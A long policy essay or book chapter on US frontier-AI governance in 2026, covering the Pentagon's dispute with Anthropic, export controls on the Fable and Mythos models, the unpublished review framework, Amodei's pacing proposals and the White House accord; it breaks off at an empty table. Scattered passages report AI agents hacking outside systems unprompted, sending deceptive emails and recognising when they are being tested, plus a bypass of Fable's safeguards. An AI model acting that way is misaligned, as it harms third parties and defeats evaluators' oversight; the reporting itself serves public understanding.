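Security is the strongest argument for fewer projects. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance a year of losing their best model to a foreign spy. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses its model in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project would attract more spies, but even if its risk were 20 per cent, that would be about half the combined risk of the five companies. A merger could also stop American companies from cutting corners to beat one another. Aschenbrenner would add that with five companies,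 five chief executives might try to seize power, and that courts and legislatures have centuries of practice at restraining governments.

Those courts and legislatures would have to supervise a secret project moving at wartime speed. Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner suggests only that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. Better security also does not require a merger. He says the government's relationship with the laboratories might resemble its relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon helps both companies protect military secrets and still makes them compete for contracts.

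## The US government takes control of model releases, February to August 2026

In 2026 the US government gained a large say over what AI companies could release, though it did not carry out the merger of the companies into one project that Aschenbrenner had predicted. In February Anthropic still decided for itself which models to sell and to whom. By August the government had used a letter to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days, and the White House had agreed on a review process with the leading companies. Congress passed no law on any of this.

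### A contract dispute

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. The formal letters followed on 3 March. No American company had received this label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

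The Pentagon's position had some democratic justification. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a supplier that can veto military operations holds a good deal of power. But the department could have defended that principle by buying from another supplier, and Google accepted the term "any lawful government purpose" in April. Hegseth went further and tried to shut Anthropic out of other companies' defence work.

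Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Officials had raised the company's risk level in an internal memo because of its dealings with the press, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

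In Washington, an appeals court sided with the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring a reasonable finding of risk but no bad motive. The judges relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge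 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

### Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

In April, while those cases were under way, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, warned about its hacking abilities and kept it from the public. The company gave access to chosen partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

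Giving defenders a head start is a sensible remedy, and nobody else could have provided it. But a private company was deciding whose systems got protection first, and hospitals and small banks outside the programme had no legal way to contest the choice. Glasswing was a small and fairly benign example of the unequal access that Howard had warned about in 2023.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

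Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with officials for weeks as they developed the approach behind the order, so it had some part in the policy that soon caused it trouble.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials run classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Biden's order had used a compute threshold, which developers could check in advance. Testing what a model can do measures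 the danger more directly, but because the tests are classified, developers cannot check their own models against them.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. This limit applies only to that section, and another section leaves the departments' existing legal powers untouched. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

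The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. It also described a shift in focus from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to export either model anywhere or share it with any foreign person, according to News Times (2026). Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users'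 nationalities that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how differently the two sides described the finding. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a few minor, already known flaws.

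Anthropic later tried the method on other models and said that all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, an attacker could still produce that attack with Fable switched off. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials could reasonably have feared that a similar trick would unlock more of Fable's capabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts still asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

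Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the administration's decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. Asked who had made the assessment, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI Safety Institute. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a strong safeguard may still leave too much risk, but the government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

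### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries. His order went much further than that rule, because it also covered Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The larger legal problem is that people who use Fable never receive the model itself. They send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

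Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply that a foreign company could ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. It finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the program's source code. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the authority plausible, because instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers.

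A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls. He had already let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but refused more innocent requests. It offered the government early access to important new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. This kind of cooperation was voluntary on 2 June, but it had become one of the conditions for Anthropic to keep its models on the market.

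### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman told customers that this was "bad news" and that the government had asked for the limited release. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The twelve-day delay was short, and it counts against the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic. It also shows how strongly a request can pressure a company when the government has just switched off a competitor's best models. Kessler was fairly explicit about this at the hearing, saying companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

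On 4 August the White House presented the finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. They agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the contents from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though one source said it doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies.

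During the review, the developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model. This could improve safety, because a company can do harm with an unreleased model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. In July Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

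The framework seems to leave out open-weight models. Smaller developers complained that customers might prefer a closed model with the government's apparent approval, and some did not know whether they could submit their own models. An official seal that only large companies can get might be a barrier to entry much like those Stigler described. The exclusion also means that an American company may hold back a closed model for 30 days while a Chinese company immediately releases an open model of similar ability.

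Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Common Cause on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. They accepted that officials might need to keep some details secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and procedure. Officials have a much stronger case for keeping the hacking tests secret than the rules for choosing trusted partners, because published tests could help an attacker or let a developer train a model to pass them.

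### Licensing without a statute

In August the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argued that these steps together amounted to licensing. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the president now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them, without clear authority from Congress. It describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but an outsider could hardly find out without published rules.

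The Center says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It objects to who holds the power now and on what terms, not to the power itself. Judge Lin's ruling later that month strengthened this objection by finding that another department had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had also celebrated the June order as proof that he was right to expel the company, although the decision to issue it was Lutnick's.

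Kessler had told the July hearing that the June order did not require a review by other agencies, and doubted that more regulation meant more security. Unlike an export licence, a letter of this kind does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The controls also ended within three weeks, which is a reasonable defence of an emergency power but a weaker defence of using one repeatedly. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the department was making major policy through private letters to single companies. One Republican asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

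"Licensing" describes what happened to Anthropic in June and, more loosely, to OpenAI. It fits the August framework less well, since a company can still legally decline to take part. The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because companies cannot read the conditions, which a licence applicant could.

### How much did fear of extinction matter?

The Pentagon said it could not rely on Claude in military operations, Trump's order dealt with hacking and the defence of computer networks, and Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence. None of the official reasons concerned extinction, and the order never mentions humanity's survival or loss of control over AI.

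Fear of extinction still had indirect effects. It led people to found Anthropic, and the company's alarming description of Mythos drew officials' attention to the danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that kept presenting its product "as a munition" should expect a government to believe it eventually. CAISI, which Kessler said assessed such risks for the government, began as an AI Safety Institute when leaders were talking about losing control of AI. The earlier warnings therefore helped create Anthropic, CAISI and the practice of testing models before release.

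Existential-risk arguments were probably not necessary for the decision, though. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s without any theory of AI catastrophe, and a program that finds unknown flaws in banks and power grids would alarm the NSA whoever had built it. The public record does not show whether wider fears about AI influenced officials, but their internal papers could.

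Other links appeared only after the decisions. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, speculated that people worried about extinction might welcome the June order because it could slow AI development, but their approval would not show that they caused it. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on 30 June, the day the controls ended. In November, eight months after the Pentagon made its decision, a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from AI in support of the Pentagon, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

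### Two proposals for a law

Two proposals for a federal law appeared in the same week as Trump's order. OpenAI published a blueprint, which Khan (2026) examines clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), a Republican and a Democrat in the House, offered a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

| | June export letter | August framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Great American AI Act draft |
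|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2018 export law, in a disputed reading | executive order, voluntary | new act of Congress | new act of Congress |
| Who judges | Commerce Department | several agencies | CAISI | private auditors with a federal licence, alongside CAISI |
| Publicity | private letter, which the press obtained | unpublished | developer publishes the findings and its response | transparency duties in the act |
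| Appeal | courts, on narrow grounds | no published procedure | little to appeal, since CAISI cannot block a release | ordinary court review, unless the final text limits it |
| Time limit | none | up to 30 days | deadline in law, after which the developer may release | 60 days to set up CAISI under the act |

Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that lets companies challenge agencies in court, so the June lawsuit had to argue that Lutnick had no power to issue the export letter.

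OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory for the most capable models but leave the decision to release with the developer. Khan thinks this is weakest against catastrophes, because publishing the findings does not stop a dangerous release and liability does not undo the harm. The deadline weakens the check further, because the developer may release the model if CAISI is too busy to finish testing it. The check would therefore fail when many powerful models arrived at once. A short extension would be safer than automatic permission. Both proposals would also override some state laws, and Khan warns that California's rules could disappear years before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

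On 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic proposed a stronger rule that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail outside tests. In the essay containing this proposal, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The House draft comes closest to the reasoning behind warnings of extinction. Under it, auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to society. At $10 million per death, the figure Shulman and Thornley used, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The model would then fail if its chance of causing them were greater than about one in 34,000. No auditor can measure a chance that small, and an auditor might ignore it because the draft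 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. The draft also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, such as the military's use of autonomous weapons, which Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over in February.

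## Proposals to slow AI development, September to December 2026

The dispute over Fable and Mythos in June was about who could use a finished model. By autumn, people were arguing about how fast companies should build the next one. The heads of the leading companies were among those asking for a slower pace.

At the end of July, before their employers acted, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. The signatories wanted to be able to slow development later but did not ask for a slowdown now, so people who disagreed about the present danger could sign it.

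In companies' tests that summer, AI agents attacked other organisations' computer systems without being told to. Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic, and a post he wrote reached people who had never followed AI safety. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers among those who posted about it. Jasmine Sun, a writer who took part in that discussion, thought that public anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrollable agents, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had done more than almost anyone to persuade the left that the danger was not a marketing trick. If this one observer's impression is right, worry about present harms helped extinction warnings find an audience, the reverse of what the critics of 2023 had feared.

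Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban gives officials less discretion than a licence does, but someone still has to decide, before anyone has built a superintelligent model, which models are close enough to fall under the ban.

### Why now and not in 2023

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. One of his two reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Some outside evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about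 twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Amodei's other reason was the worst of the summer's incidents, which involved OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall far short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

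Amodei still thinks the pause requested in the 2023 open letter made little sense at the time, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. In his view, current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

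This is a reasonable answer about research, but the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted time to create regulators and track large pools of computing power, and neither task required a model that could scheme. Amodei now complains that laws take a long time to pass. Anthropic had also gone from following OpenAI to leading the race, and in the KU Leuven race model, leaders are the ones who find a pause attractive.

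### The September plan

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could begin in any order.

The first is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the desks, badges and laptops they would get. They would report incidents, check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI soon followed. The company chooses the evaluators, pays to host them, and can end the arrangement. It can publish a reply to their criticism, but there is no formal appeal because the evaluators cannot order it to do anything.

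Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. American antitrust law is an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver. The companies would decide the limits, with the government's permission, and customers would wait longer for better models. Customers or smaller rivals who thought the deal harmed them could normally sue, but a waiver might take that right away.

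Finally, the United States and its allies would seek agreements with China. Amodei would begin with narrow ones, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, possibly followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In the meantime he wants tighter controls on chips, because he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. Governments would make these agreements and be the only parties bound by them, and no court could settle disputes between them.

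### Five principles for a law

In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block the release of models that fail outside tests. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress make that power also cover training and a company's internal use, because a model can do harm, or help build a more dangerous one, before any customer sees it.

The table draws on summaries of the five principles in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article that still describes the plan in detail. The last two columns are based partly on how American regulation usually works.

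| Measure | Who decides | Whom it binds | Who pays | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training, internal use or release | The company writes it, and evaluators or regulators see the sensitive parts | Frontier companies | The company | Nobody needs to, since an assessment blocks nothing |
| Compulsory tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other security risks | Agencies or testers they license, with a power to block | Frontier companies | Taxpayers or the company for the tests, the company for any delay | The company, through "a defined administrative process" |
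| Embedded evaluators | The government, or private bodies it licenses | Frontier companies | Taxpayers for officials, probably the company for private evaluators | The company, if it thinks the access demanded is unlawful |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build the next | Congress sets perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency may extend it | Companies with a significantly more capable model | The company, in slower research | The company, against an extension |
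| Safety requirements that rise with capability | A qualified agency, such as CAISI, sets thresholds and may block | Companies whose models pass a threshold | The company, and customers who wait | The company, in court unless Congress limits review |

In each case the company has the best chance of appealing. Someone who thought an agency had let a dangerous model through would have a harder time, because American courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own.

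The waiting period is the newest idea in the list. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose researchers using the current model need *R* days to build the next generation, and that a new model would make them *k* times as fast. Without a rule they need *R*/*k* days. If they must work at the old speed for the first *w* days, they need *w* + (*R* − *w*)/*k*. The rule therefore costs them

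*w* × (1 − 1/*k*) days,

provided that *w* is shorter than *R*.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule slows development little while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more once AI does most of their work. If a generation takes 180 days at the old speed and a new model speeds up research tenfold, a company could build the next one in 18 days. A 90-day wait before using the new model would stretch that to 99 days, because the company would do half the work at the old speed and the other half in nine days. This is a good property for a safety rule, because the rule slows development more as the danger grows, and nobody has to predict when that will happen.

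It also has gaps. A company could release many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Safety research would probably be exempt, even though much of what makes a model easier to control also makes it more useful. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pausing" as a goal.

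The rule on rising safety requirements would give the regulator more discretion than any of the others, because an agency could stop any model that lacked the required safeguards, even one that posed no imminent danger. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

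That is somewhat unfair, since Amodei wants blocking orders to follow a set procedure and asked in June for protection against political favouritism. But a procedure helps only if a court can enforce it quickly, and Judge Lin took almost six months to rule on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If an agency blocked a company's model for that long, the company might win its case only after competitors had overtaken it.

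Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas OpenAI's blueprint and the House draft would both override some state rules. Under his plan, states could still set stricter rules in those areas if the federal agency were weak or captured.

### Who would watch the companies

Anthropic's evaluators have drawn the sharpest criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one who earns as much will depend on the same investors. Karpf expects a relationship like that between Enron and its accountants,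 Arthur Andersen, who approved the energy company's books until it collapsed in 2001.

The November proposal would solve part of this problem, because evaluators would have a legal right to be there and could come directly from the government. Licensing private evaluators would help less. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that the government had also certified the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one refused to give the top rating, the bank went to a more lenient one. American banks also pay fees that fund their government supervisors, but they cannot dismiss an examiner they dislike. A law could do the same for AI by charging companies a levy and having the regulator assign the evaluators.

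Critics have also questioned METR, which Amodei named as an example of a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, although they have given it computing credits and free access to models. It announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists.

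Anthropic does not pay METR, but personal ties could still compromise METR's independence. AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator may hesitate to offend friends and possible future employers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is weak evidence that METR is independent, because the finding supports Amodei's case for pacing. A report that Anthropic badly wanted to suppress would be stronger evidence.

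Karpf quotes a different complaint, from the writer SE Gyges, that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This complaint would apply whoever funded METR. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Accenture can supply the staff, but it would be judging a client that pays it $200 million a year. ChinaTalk puts funding for CAISI, the government's testing centre, at $10 million.

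AI companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access because they want to protect their trade secrets, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Evaluators who see a problem may also lack the authority to act on it. OpenAI released its Astra model even though outside testers had told the company that they could not tell whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The testers were unsure partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

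### Testing the charge of self-interest

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require competitors to do what Anthropic already does. The American Conservative says the proposals would benefit every large AI company at the expense of newcomers. Anthropic's large rivals should have opposed the plan if it mainly hurt them, but welcomed it if it would create a cartel that included them.

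The rivals, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). This counts against Karpf's version, but only slightly, because agreeing required little of them. Altman accepted the evaluators and the general idea of pacing, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

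The charge that the plan would create a cartel is more serious. AI companies spend heavily on training because they fear a competitor will overtake them, and an agreement to slow down would let them all spend less. *The American Conservative* compares the plan with the price-fixing trade associations that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in a more progressive magazine, calls the antitrust exemption "a ruse".

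An agreement that slows a dangerous race will almost always save the companies money, so the saving doesn't show why they want one. The American Conservative also says that these companies are "not exactly profitable". That fits OpenAI but not Anthropic, which has had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf. The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of the companies' motive. A cartel needs to control prices or keep newcomers out. Companies that only wanted time for safety work could let a regulator set and publish the limits, keep prices and sales out of their talks, and let the waiver expire.

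Whether the plan would keep newcomers out depends on which companies count as frontier companies. Amodei says the rules would spare smaller firms. Hot Air cites a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now use. At the 2023 prices used earlier, training a model at that threshold costs about $14 million. If the draft has this threshold and no revenue test like California's, it would burden some startups and fit Stigler's theory much better than SB 53 did. The objection that it keeps newcomers out would mostly fail if the draft includes a revenue test.

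David Sacks warned of a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. A slow agency would hurt a startup with one product more than a company with several. Sacks proposed relying instead on product liability, which lets injured people sue. Amodei wants to keep liability but not rely on it alone, and a simple calculation supports him for the largest risks. According to Hot Air, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public. At $10 million per death, that would compensate the families of 150,000 people. Shareholders would lose nothing more from any harm beyond that, so the threat of lawsuits does little to discourage a company from taking a small chance of a much larger disaster.

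Anthropic has made real sacrifices. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it can better detect misuse. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve future ones. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that the measures besides the postponement make this more than a simple delay. But Diario TI notes that Amodei describes those measures as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

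Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay caution. Amodei says that no incident caused it. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, which is a fair argument for having evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9 per cent that day, though investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

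Karpf's best evidence is that Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November, after warning investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its sale, saying it wanted to be able to make confident safety decisions, but it was also losing money and reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Even a sincere sacrifice may do little for safety. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, and nothing obliged its competitors to slow down. The leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can hurt one company's position while barely changing the date when somebody builds a dangerous model. The best argument for a law is that most of the benefit comes only when the other companies slow down too.

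### The White House accord

President Trump first responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI) with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

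The accord is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
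4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

Under the accord, each company decides what its controls should be, chooses and pays its own auditor, and faces no penalty if it ignores the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. It also gives outsiders, including ordinary citizens and the auditor, no way to challenge a company's decision.

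The second layer already looked doubtful on the day of the signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If executives can ignore a safety team's warnings, the team adds little unless the board committee is prepared to overrule the executives. OpenAI's directors lost their jobs after trying something similar in 2023.

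Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Both could find support in the text, which says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

At the meeting Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Wæver's worry about treating problems as matters of security applies here. An intelligence chief can learn about foreign AI programmes and cyberattacks, but much of that work is secret, which makes it hard for companies and voters to challenge.

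### Beijing's reply

China's government rejected Amodei's plan but did not reject the idea that AI is dangerous. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology, according to Hot Air and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

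The Chinese complaint has a reasonable basis. Amodei wants China to discuss limits while the United States restricts China's access to chips to widen the American lead. Soviet officials objected to a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan. Amodei's worry is also reasonable from Washington's side. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If new models double the speed of research and companies build two generations a year, a 90-day wait would set them back about three months a year, or a quarter to half of that lead.

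Hot Air notes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, which was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The warning does not show that China's leadership would accept inspections, and Chinese researchers are themselves working towards recursive self-improvement. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map towards AI that improves the methods used to build its successors. The two governments have nonetheless taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in November. A hotline would be useful in a crisis, but it would not require either side to slow down.

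### What the government granted

| Request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
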